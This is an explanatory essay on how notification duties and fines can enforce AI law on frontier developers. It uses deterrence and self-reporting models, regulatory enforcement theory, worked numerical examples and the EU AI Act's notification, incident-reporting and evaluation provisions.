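# Notification Duties and Fines as Ways to Enforce the Law on Frontier AI Developers

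## What notification duties and fines are

Notification duties and fines are legal tools for regulating companies, and recent laws on advanced AI combine them. A notification duty requires a company to give an authority specified information, but not to get the authority's permission before proceeding. A fine, or monetary penalty, is a sum that an authority or a court orders a company to pay to the state for breaking a rule. In AI law, both tools apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Both are difficult to use because the developer knows far more than the authority about its models and what goes wrong with them.

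The first difficulty is deciding whom the law covers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules, defines the models it would cover by capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. It concedes that someone must then judge how likely a model is to have such capabilities before anyone knows whether the rules apply. Legislatures have usually used cruder markers that an outsider can check more easily, chiefly the amount of computation used in training and sometimes the company's revenue.

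Even when a notification duty covers a company, the regulator still knows less than the company does. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier, and some of what they know is tacit, so it is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know about limitations and failure modes in their models but do not know how customers will use them, and that a company in the supply chain may be unaware that it has created a risk. A notification duty can therefore give the state only what the company already knows, unless the law also requires the company to investigate.

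### Three forms of notification

Some notification duties apply before or at release. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of training compute. Others apply after something has gone wrong, when a company must file an incident report within a deadline set by law, as California requires for critical safety incidents. The third form is the request for information, in which an authority formally demands documents or answers from a named company. The Commission can send one to a developer whose safety testing it wants to examine.

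A company has to recognise for itself when it must file a release notice or incident report, and if it files nothing, the authority may never find out. A company cannot overlook a request for information or ignore it unnoticed, but the authority must already know enough to ask the right company the right question.

Designing a notification duty also means deciding what the company must report and to whom. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that information about development and deployment go only to government, and that information about risks, harms and mitigations also go to other developers and independent experts. The paper acknowledges that the two categories overlap considerably, so a company might worry about revealing trade secrets to other developers.

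A legislature can write reporting duties more precisely than most safety rules, which makes violations easier to punish. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which asks how detailed AI regulation should be, recommends quite specific reporting requirements, because the relevant categories of information are relatively clear and developers already publish model cards (short standard descriptions of a model). An authority can show that a required document is missing far more easily than it can show that a company's safety measures were inadequate. This is true of documents due on a known date, but for an incident report, the authority first has to find out that there was an incident.

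### Notification is not licensing

A notification duty requires a company to file information with an authority but lets it proceed without approval. A licensing regime can require the same paperwork, but the company must wait for approval before releasing its model. If the authority does nothing, a model subject only to notification can therefore be released, while one that needs a license cannot.

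Licensing therefore gives the state a lot of leverage, since a refusal can waste all the money spent developing a product. It is also hard to set up. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The companion policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing needs a dedicated agency and either eligibility criteria or standards for evaluating models before they reach the market, all of which would take months if not years to establish. At worst, the brief adds, licensing could burden smaller companies, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market in a few rich firms. Many of these worries also apply to disclosure and registration, so they are not enough to show that notification is better.

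Politics in the United States has pushed in the same direction. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly barred reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

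A state that gives up the power to withhold approval needs another way to make companies take its rules seriously, and it usually uses fines.

### Fines, their caps and their neighbours

A penalty cap is the highest fine the law allows. Legislatures set it in four ways: as a fixed sum, as a share of the company's turnover, as an amount per violation, or as an amount per day. The choice matters more than it may seem. Take an imaginary developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion:

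| Kind of cap | Imaginary example | Highest fine | What the total depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing; it is the same for every company |
| Share of turnover | 3% | $300 million | The company's size |
| Per violation | $1 million each | $1 million for one, $20 million for twenty | How the authority or court counts violations |
| Per day | $100,000 a day | $6 million after 60 days | How long the breach lasts |

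The fixed sum comes to 0.01% of this developer's turnover. A per-violation cap can lead to disputes over how many violations occurred. For example, a company that applies one defective safety policy to twenty models has arguably committed either one violation or twenty. A daily fine works well for a missing report, because it grows until the report arrives, but poorly for an accident that is over in an hour. Laws also combine methods, as the European Union does by taking the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. California caps its penalty per violation.

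A company has reason to care more about the expected penalty than about the cap on the fine. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught and fined, so a 1% chance of paying $300 million has an expected cost of $3 million.

Damages, corrective orders and injunctions often appear alongside fines. Damages compensate victims for harm, whereas a fine goes to the state and needs no victim. Damages are therefore poorly suited to enforcing notification duties, since a late form seldom injures anyone who could sue. A corrective order is a binding instruction to change a practice, or to restrict or withdraw a product. An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. A company under a corrective order or an injunction may not lawfully carry on as before, whereas one that has only paid a fine may treat it as a cost of business and continue.

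### An obligation and a sanction

A notification duty is an obligation that specifies what a company must do, while a fine is a sanction for failing to meet an obligation. Asking which works better therefore compares two different kinds of thing, if the question is taken literally. A legislature can adopt both and use fines to back the notification duty.

An authority has to decide how much to rely on information from companies, which can be hard to verify. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes how the British sea fishing quota system depended heavily on crews reporting their own catches. Inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, crews under-reported and misdeclared extensively, and nobody could determine how many breaches went undetected. The authority received a steady supply of reports but could not tell how reliable they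 were. Frontier developers are far fewer and easier to find than fishing boats, but events inside their computer systems are at least as hard to observe from outside.

The legislature must also set the size of two fines, one for failing to report and one for the underlying breach, meaning the unsafe practice or broken safety rule that a report might reveal. A heavy fine for the breach gives a company a reason to avoid breaches, but also a reason to hide one that has already happened. A heavy fine for failing to report discourages hiding, provided that the authority has some chance of discovering the failure.

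This tension is most acute in self-reporting, in which a company tells the authority about its own breach or incident before the authority finds it. Some legislatures respond with leniency, a rule that lowers or waives the penalty for a company that reports itself. Leniency widens the gap between the penalty for confessing and the penalty for being found out without raising any cap on fines, but the state gives up some punishment for the breach itself.

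### Escalation

The size of a fine also matters less, or at least differently, if the authority seldom imposes one. Under escalation, the authority starts with dialogue and moves to heavier measures only if the company does not comply. The classic account is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They wanted to end a long dispute between those who thought that companies obey only under threat and those who trusted in persuasion.

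John Scholz's work on enforcement as a repeated game describes a strategy called tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates as long as the company does, punishes the company if it cheats, and forgives it and cooperates again if it returns to compliance. Both sides do better under lasting cooperation than in a prolonged conflict, where the company spends money on evasion and the regulator spends money on litigation.

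Regulators have two reasons to begin with dialogue, even though some companies will abuse it. First, punishment takes resources away from inspection. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, a mining inspectorate that prefers punishment spends more time in court than in mines. Second, some people comply without being threatened. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, nursing home managers often spent heavily to comply even when refusing carried almost no legal risk, because it was the law or because they thought it right. Treating such people as cheats gives them a reason to resist.

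For a regime built on notification, though, the fieldwork's findings about information are probably more important. Inspectors who acted like tough enforcers learned little, while friendlier ones got tip-offs that they could then use to punish. Those findings come from face-to-face workplace visits, which differ from written filings that a company's lawyers have reviewed. It still seems plausible that engineers and safety staff who talk to an authority directly would tell a friendlier official more.

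Regulators are not supposed to rely on dialogue alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20% of firms would comply with any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. The percentages are an experienced official's guess and can't be carried over to AI, but the reasoning still applies, because willing companies may stop complying if they see a competitor profit from cheating.

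A regulator whose only power is to shut a company down will almost never use it, so the threat is not credible. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid with persuasion at its broad base, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, and temporary and then permanent loss of a licence. Each time a company refuses to comply, the regulator moves up a level, which also makes stalling unprofitable. They predicted that the heavier the sanction at the top, the more cases the regulator could settle at the bottom.

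Their evidence for this was suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's online summary of the theory, lists later studies that he regards as evidence of its effectiveness. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges that the heavy sanction at the peak is expensive and strains the state's capacity.

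Regulators with weak fines can sometimes get by on bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who had only derisory fines behind them and relied on hinting at the humiliation of a court appearance. They doubted that this would last in a more litigious country, where one determined company could expose the bluff. Frontier developers can afford to do that. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that frequent small fines don't help, because the US workplace safety agency's "flea-bite fines" destroyed cooperation and brought none of the benefits of tough enforcement.

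Fines are in the middle of the enforcement pyramid. Revoking a licence is at the top, but an authority can't do that if developers don't need a licence. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, note that some regimes allow escalation only to the middle levels. An AI law whose strongest sanction is a capped fine is one such regime. To escalate further, the authority needs the power to issue corrective orders that restrict or withdraw a model.

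### When the first failure is too costly

Escalation depends on the authority dealing with the company again and on the first failure being tolerable. Gunningham and Sinclair reject a graduated response where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage, and where the parties have no continuing relationship. Baldwin and Black also report the criticism that potentially catastrophic risks may call for immediate use of the upper levels of enforcement. They add that the constant threat of severe sanctions can make voluntary compliance at the lower levels impossible.

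The lack of a continuing relationship is a minor worry here, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and they will deal with the same authorities over one model after another. The worry about catastrophe is serious, because an authority cannot work through warning letters while a model is helping someone carry out an attack. Escalation can be very slow even where the danger is well understood. Gunningham and Sinclair recount how the US nuclear industry's own safety body spent five years trying to get an uncooperative plant to comply before it turned to the government regulator, which had the power to close the plant.

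Whether the objection applies depends on which obligation the company has broken. A late release notice or an incomplete answer to a request is usually tolerable the first time, and a warning followed by a growing fine is a sensible response. An unsafe release may not be tolerable even once. Failing to report an incident may or may not be tolerable, because the incident could be trivial or still spreading, and the authority cannot tell which until someone reports it.

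Larger fines do not fully answer the objection, because the state collects them after the fact. They can prevent an accident only if the prospect of paying changes what the developer does beforehand. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective oversight becomes ineffective at managing risk once AI systems act autonomously. If they are right, information that arrives before release matters more, as do corrective orders that an authority can issue immediately, without first trying gentler steps.

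## How a developer weighs reporting against silence

A developer that discovers it has broken the law can report the breach to the authority or stay silent, and the fines for each choice help determine which costs less. Economists usually start from *Crime and Punishment*, in which Becker (1968) assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) is greater than what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

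A company that cares only about money breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $100 million to a developer. If it has a one in five chance of paying a $600 million fine, the expected penalty is $120 million, so it runs the tests. If the chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is $60 million, so it skips them.

The state could respond by doubling the fine or by doubling the chance of detection. Becker explained that raising the fine is tempting because catching offenders takes police and court resources, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to everybody else. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can save money by making detection very rare and the fine correspondingly large. But offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionate rise in the punishment,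 and he thought the evidence on serious crime in the United States fit this pattern. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. An authority may well likewise hesitate to fine a leading AI company billions of dollars for failing to file a form.

### Adding the choice to report

In Becker's basic model, the offender decides only whether to offend. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add the option of confessing and find that it has two advantages. The authority need not spend money on detecting those who confess, and those who confess face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

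A company that cares only about money will confess if confessing is cheaper than the expected penalty for silence. Five quantities matter:

- H is the fine for the underlying breach.
- N is the fine for not reporting it.
- p is the chance that the authority discovers the silence and collects both fines.
- c is the cost of reporting, which includes staff time, delays to a release, leaks and lawsuits.
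- r is the share of H that the law charges a company that reports itself, so r = 1 means no leniency and r = 0 means that the state waives the fine.

Reporting costs c + rH for certain, while silence costs p(H + N) on average. The company therefore reports if

c + rH < p(H + N).

H and N are the fines the company expects an authority or court to impose, which may be far below the legal caps.

### A worked example

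A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $20 billion, so a 3% fine would be $600 million. It has a one in five chance of discovery (p = 0.2), and reporting would cost it $10 million.

| Fine for the breach (H) | Fine for not reporting (N) | Share charged to a reporter (r) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1m | Not applicable | $10m | $0.2m | Silence |
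| $600m | $0 | 1 | $610m | $120m | Silence |
| $600m | $0 | 0.5 | $310m | $120m | Silence |
| $600m | $0 | 0.1 | $70m | $120m | Reporting |
| $600m | $600m | 1 | $610m | $240m | Silence |
| $600m | $600m | 0.3 | $190m | $240m | Reporting |

If reporting costs a company $10 million and the only penalty for failing to report is $1 million, better detection won't persuade it to report. Even if the company knew it would be caught, it would rather pay the penalty.

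A $600 million fine for the breach makes silence much more attractive if the law offers no leniency. A company that reports pays $610 million, while one that keeps quiet has an 80% chance of paying nothing. A 50% discount is far too small to change this. The break-even value of r is about 0.18, so the state has to waive roughly 82% of the fine before reporting becomes cheaper. Without any discount, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $2,450 million, which is more than 12% of the company's turnover.

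Rearranging the condition shows where these numbers come from:

c < (p − r)H + pN.

A larger fine for the breach, H, encourages reporting only if r, the share of the fine charged to a company that reports, is smaller than p, the chance of discovery. If r is larger than p, raising the fine gives the company more reason to hide the breach. A large fine can therefore suppress reports unless the law treats companies that report much more leniently than those the authority catches.

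But leniency can't make up for a very high cost of reporting. If leaks, lawsuits and lost time raise c to $130 million, the company keeps quiet even when the state waives the whole fine, because silence costs only $120 million. Keeping reports confidential would then probably do more good than any discount.

### Fines as a share of turnover

Legislatures set fines as a share of turnover so that large companies will notice them. The cost of reporting need not grow with turnover, though, and this makes the incentive to report uneven. With the same assumptions, a 3% fine for the breach and no fine for silence:

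| Turnover | Fine for the breach | Expected cost of silence | Largest share a reporter would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $30m | $6m | None; a full waiver is not enough |
| $5bn | $150m | $30m | 13% |
| $20bn | $600m | $120m | 18% |
| $100bn | $3bn | $600m | 20% |

The developer with a turnover of $1 billion would rather risk an expected penalty of $6 million than spend $10 million on a report. This is a problem with AI because a young company can raise enough money to train a very capable model before it has many sales. Setting the fine at the higher of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum helps if the fixed sum is large enough. In this example it would have to exceed $50 million, even if the fine is fully waived for companies that report.

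Turnover is also a poor measure of what a company gains from a breach. A developer that releases a model early hopes to win customers whose spending is not part of last year's turnover. A technology group may have a very large turnover from advertising or cloud computing and gain little from any one model. A percentage fine therefore deters some companies far more than others, even when their models are equally dangerous.

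### Leniency makes the breach cheaper too

A developer that expects a discount for reporting may take it into account when deciding whether to break the rule. In the example, silence costs $120 million on average, so a breach worth $100 million would lose money. If developers that report their breaches owe only a tenth of the fine, the developer can commit the breach, report it at a cost of $70 million and make $30 million.

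Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) warn of this effect in *Profitable Misconduct*. They show that when deterrence is already weak and harmful misconduct is profitable, discounts for self-reporting or for compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable.

In principle, the state can avoid the problem by offering only as much leniency as it needs. With r at 0.18, reporting costs $118 million, just below the $120 million for silence, so the company reports and a breach worth $100 million is still unprofitable. But the right discount depends on p and c, which vary between companies and which the authority can only guess. If a developer puts its chance of discovery at one in ten instead of one in five, silence costs it $60 million and it won't report. A larger discount could persuade it to report, but would also make the breach cheaper for every other developer.

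Raising N avoids much of this trade-off because it makes silence more expensive without rewarding the breach. If the fine for failing to report were $600 million, the state could charge reporters 38% of the fine for the breach and still receive their reports. Reporting would then cost $238 million, which would deter breaches more strongly than before. But some companies fail to report because they do not know that anything has happened.

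### Audits and honest ignorance

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a law that requires firms to report security breaches to an authority. Two identical firms decide how much to spend on security, and an attack on one can spread to the other. Each firm detects only some of its breaches and decides whether to report those. In the paper's illustrations, firms miss a fifth of all breaches, which Laube and Böhme consider an optimistic assumption. The authority audits firms at random, and an audit always finds any unreported breach.

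Without audits, firms won't report if reporting costs them anything, however large the sanction. With audits, they report only if the probability of an audit is at least c/(c + N), where c is the cost of reporting and N is the sanction. If the two are equal, the authority must audit at least half of all firms. For Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, Laube and Böhme calculate that this would mean more than 40,000 audits.

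Their condition is slightly more favourable to reporting than the formula above, because a silent firm that fails an audit bears the cost of disclosure as well as the sanction. With a $10 million cost and a $1 million fine, the firm would report once the chance of discovery reached 91%, whereas in the simpler formula it never would. Their version is more realistic for lawsuits and bad publicity, which will probably follow however the authority learns of the breach, but not for staff time, which a company saves if it never writes a report. The difference hardly matters when the fine is $600 million, since the break-even share only moves from 18.3% to 18.7%.

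The more important result is that enforcement can be unfair, because an audit can't distinguish a firm that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it, and both are sanctioned. The authority can audit less if it raises the sanction, but firms that were merely ignorant then face the higher sanction too. Too much enforcement can also push firms to spend more on security than it is worth to society. Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting makes most sense when reporting costs little, firms are good at detecting breaches, attacks spread easily between firms, and the authority can turn reports into useful advice. They had no empirical evidence on the last point and called such laws questionable without it.

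Auditing a large share of frontier AI developers is easier than auditing a large share of German businesses because there are far fewer of them. If a law covers ten developers, auditing half of them takes five audits. But it is much less plausible that each audit would find everything. An inspector may be able to confirm from records that somebody copied a database, but may need weeks to establish whether an AI agent did something dangerous during a long test, even with full access to the logs. A low rate of discovery per audit reduces p, just as a low number of audits does.

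### Monitoring that produces evidence

So far p has been fixed, but a company can influence it. Detailed logs, internal investigations and written records from safety staff make it easier for an authority to prove a breach later. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes may discourage it from monitoring them, because monitoring prevents some crimes but also makes the company more likely to be punished for the others.

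Suppose a developer that does little monitoring has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering a breach if one occurs. With a fine of $600 million, the developer's expected penalty is $12 million a year. Better monitoring cuts the chance of a breach to 6%, but the evidence it produces raises the chance of discovery to 40%. The expected penalty rises to $14.4 million, even before the developer pays for the monitoring. The fine therefore discourages monitoring, even though society would benefit from fewer breaches.

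Leniency can reverse this. If the penalty falls to $70 million when the company reports, its expected penalty with monitoring is 6% of that, or $4.2 million a year. Without monitoring, the company can't get the lower penalty because it doesn't know what to report, so its expected penalty remains $12 million.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare the traditional rule, which holds a company liable for its employees' wrongdoing whatever it did to prevent it, with rules that reduce liability for companies that run compliance programmes or report wrongdoing. They note that some American states went further and granted a legal privilege to environmental audit reports. Such a privilege gives a company less reason to avoid monitoring itself, because nobody can use its findings against it, but it may also deprive the authority of its best evidence.

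*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, which points the other way. It finds that firms with a duty to report may spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices shift their spending back towards prevention. The two results are compatible because they concern different fines. A fine for the breach itself discourages a company from looking for breaches, since finding one exposes it to the fine. But a fine for failing to report encourages it to look harder, if the fine also applies to companies that did not know about the breach.

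If a notification law punishes only companies that knowingly fail to report, it spares those that honestly missed something, but it rewards companies for staying unaware of problems. A legislature could instead require a minimum level of monitoring and punish companies that fall below it, although the authority would then have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate.

### Companies that cannot pay and managers who do not

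A fine can't take more than a company has. Suppose a developer would be insolvent after losing $60 million. If it keeps quiet about a breach that carries a $600 million fine, it has a one in five chance of losing $60 million, an expected loss of $12 million. If it reports and receives a 90% discount, the remaining $60 million fine still makes it insolvent. The discount that persuaded a rich company to report would not persuade this one, which would need an almost complete waiver. Corrective orders are more useful against such companies because the orders work regardless of how much money they have.

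Large companies can pose a similar problem if a penalty would destroy them. Hamdani and Klement discuss Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its criminal conviction. They show that harsh penalties on a professional firm may discourage monitoring within it, contrary to the common assumption that the threat of going out of business gives a firm powerful reasons to prevent misconduct. They also identify conditions under which civil fines might deter better. The result may not carry over to AI developers, which are not accounting partnerships, but it is a reason to doubt that the harshest penalty is always the most effective.

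The formula also treats the company as a single person. In practice, an engineer may discover the incident, a lawyer may decide whether the law requires a report, and an executive whose bonus depends on the next release may have the final say. Admati and colleagues show that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether the state targets the corporation or the managers themselves. A shareholder might prefer the $70 million cost of reporting to the $120 million risk of silence, while the executive prefers silence because any fine will probably arrive after he has left.

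Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, concludes that the state generally needs to hold both individuals and corporations liable to deter corporate crime optimally, and that for most important crimes, corporate liability should be structured differently from the individual liability that Becker's model recommends. Personal liability can discourage reporting, because an engineer who fears prosecution may be unwilling to write down what went wrong. Whistleblower protection has the opposite effect and raises p, because any employee who knows about a breach could reveal it to the authority.

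### Staying outside the law

Some developers may be able to avoid the choice by arranging their business so that the duty doesn't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies such behaviour under the European Union's AI Act and calls it "avoision", meaning conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. A company might try to keep its system outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or fit into a category with lighter duties.

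Chrysler used the last tactic with a vehicle it designed in 2001 to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules than a passenger car. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then tore out the rear seats to turn them back into trucks. An AI company might similarly add a human reviewer to an automated system and argue that the system is no longer autonomous enough to meet the legal definition.

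Yew and colleagues argue that high compliance costs give companies a reason to get around the Act, and that heavy penalties give them a reason to do so without openly breaking it. This limits what larger fines can achieve. A developer that expects reporting to cost $70 million and silence to carry a $120 million risk may prefer to spend $50 million on staying outside the law's scope. Duties that depend on training compute may be especially easy to avoid, since a developer can plan a training run to stay below a published threshold. Much of this remains hypothetical. The Act was still new when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they drew many of their examples from other fields because there was little documentation of companies doing this in AI.

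### Races to release

Competition changes the calculation most, because it can make a breach extremely profitable and the delay from reporting it extremely costly. If skipping safety work raises a developer's chance of winning a $50 billion market by five percentage points, skipping it is worth $2.5 billion, and an expected penalty of $120 million would hardly deter it. If a report leads to a month's delay and each month of lead is worth $200 million, c is far above the $120 million that silence costs, and no amount of leniency will make reporting worthwhile.

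*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race to develop AI using evolutionary game theory, in which participants copy the strategies that earn the most. Teams can follow safety precautions, which is slower and more expensive, or skip them, which is faster but risks a disaster and a reprimand. If the race can be won quickly, teams that skip precautions tend to come out ahead, which harms society. But teams' interests conflict with society's only under certain combinations of risk and timing. Under others, regulation may achieve nothing or slow down useful work, and when the race is long, society even benefits from more risk-taking under some conditions.

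Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) compared punishing unsafe teams with rewarding safe ones in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Punishment could slow down unsafe teams, but it could also reduce innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards sped up development while keeping it safe, without the same danger of over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let teams choose whether to pledge to act safely, and sanctioned only those who broke their pledges. This led to better results for society than imposing the same sanctions on everybody.

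These models support looking beyond fines, but they are of little use for understanding reporting. The teams in them do not decide whether to report their own unsafe behaviour, and the modeller sets the chance that someone detects it. Rewarding safety also requires someone to check which teams have been safe, so the problem of getting that information remains.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race between AI teams and found that danger can increase as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. If so, it is safer for the authority to keep reports about a model's capabilities confidential than to let competitors see them. But sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw could help rivals avoid it.

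### When a fine becomes a price

These calculations all assume that a fine only adds to the cost of breaking a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) challenged that assumption in *A Fine Is a Price*, a field study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six centres. Parents more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child. The other four centres were left unchanged for comparison.

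Lateness at the six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. The centres removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high until the study ended after twenty weeks. The comparison group had no similar increase.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and they may have inferred from the fine that nothing worse was coming. The fine may also have led parents who had felt they were imposing on a teacher's kindness to see the extra time as a service with a price, and abolishing the fine did not bring back the old feeling.

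Something similar could happen with a notification duty. Suppose embarrassment and objections from staff who dislike breaking the law make silence cost a developer the equivalent of $15 million. The developer will then file a report that costs $10 million, even without the threat of a fine. Now the legislature introduces a $1 million fine for not reporting, which adds only $0.2 million to the expected cost of silence. If executives come to see the fine as the price of keeping quiet, and the other costs fall to $5 million, silence costs $5.2 million and the developer stops reporting. A small fine might weaken the motivation of people like Braithwaite's nursing home managers, who often complied because it was the law.

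The comparison has limits. The study covered ten centres in one city and tested one fine, which was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. Parents couldn't hide their lateness, so the experiment is evidence about willingness to comply, not about concealment. A public finding that an AI company broke the law may also carry a stigma that a late-pickup charge doesn't, and it could lead to lawsuits or stricter rules.

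Evidence from organisations is therefore more relevant. In *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, Holmås and colleagues (2010) studied Norwegian municipalities that had to provide long-term care for patients leaving hospital. Patients stayed in hospital longer where hospitals could fine municipalities for delays, although the fines were meant to shorten stays. The researchers took this as a sign that the fines had weakened the municipalities' willingness to cooperate. Municipalities are public bodies, though, and may have had more goodwill to lose than a commercial developer does.

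The most common reply to the day-care study is that the fine was too small. Lin and Yang (2006) titled their theoretical response *Fine Enough or Don't Fine at All*. A fine of several hundred dollars would surely have brought most parents back on time, even if it changed how they felt about the teacher. For a notification duty, the equivalent is a fine for silence that, multiplied by the chance of discovery, clearly exceeds the cost of reporting. Under the assumptions used here, and with no fine for the breach, the fine for silence would have to be more than $50 million, fifty times the $1 million fine in the first row of the example.

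## The European Union: notification first, with turnover-based fines behind it

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine frontier developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, the rate used to calculate the $600 million fine in the earlier worked example.

The AI Act puts notification first. A developer must tell the Commission that it has a model of the most advanced kind, report serious incidents involving that model, and answer the Commission's formal questions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can test the model, and the Commission can demand changes and impose fines. By December 2026, the Commission had publicly gone no further than asking formal questions.

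### Telling the Commission about a model

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). That is a hundred times the figure the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

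Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers normally plan the computation for a large training run in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply before continuing.

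A company whose model meets the threshold can contest the classification in the same notice. It must give well-substantiated arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the company, so the model keeps the classification if the arguments don't persuade the Commission.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Developers therefore gain less by deliberately keeping a training run just below the threshold. A company must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider such a designation, and must give new reasons.

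If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns it exists. Finding out is easy when the company sells the model to the public and much harder when only its own staff use it. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a competitor or researcher could notice that a well-known model is missing.

### Reporting serious incidents

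Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect cybersecurity, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", which leaves room for dispute about how long a provider may take.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply, is more precise. Its safety and security chapter sets a deadline for the first report according to the kind of harm:

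| What the model was involved in | Deadline once the company knows of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

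While the incident continues, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. The deadline for the first report is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, which makes sense because an attack may still be spreading, so an early warning is more likely to prevent further harm.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Non-signatories must still report serious incidents, but they have no fixed deadline. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the eighth day has broken its commitment under the Code, but the Commission would presumably have to show that the delay also broke the Act before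 imposing a fine.

The Code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that investigates slowly therefore has more time to report, and the deadline never starts for a company that doesn't find out.

### Answering formal questions

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to prepare, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work.

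The company must answer. It may have its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible for any mistakes or omissions.

### Evaluations and corrective measures

If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first requesting information. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation is the Commission's best protection against the weakness found in the British fishing quotas, because it produces evidence that the company did not write itself.

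Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

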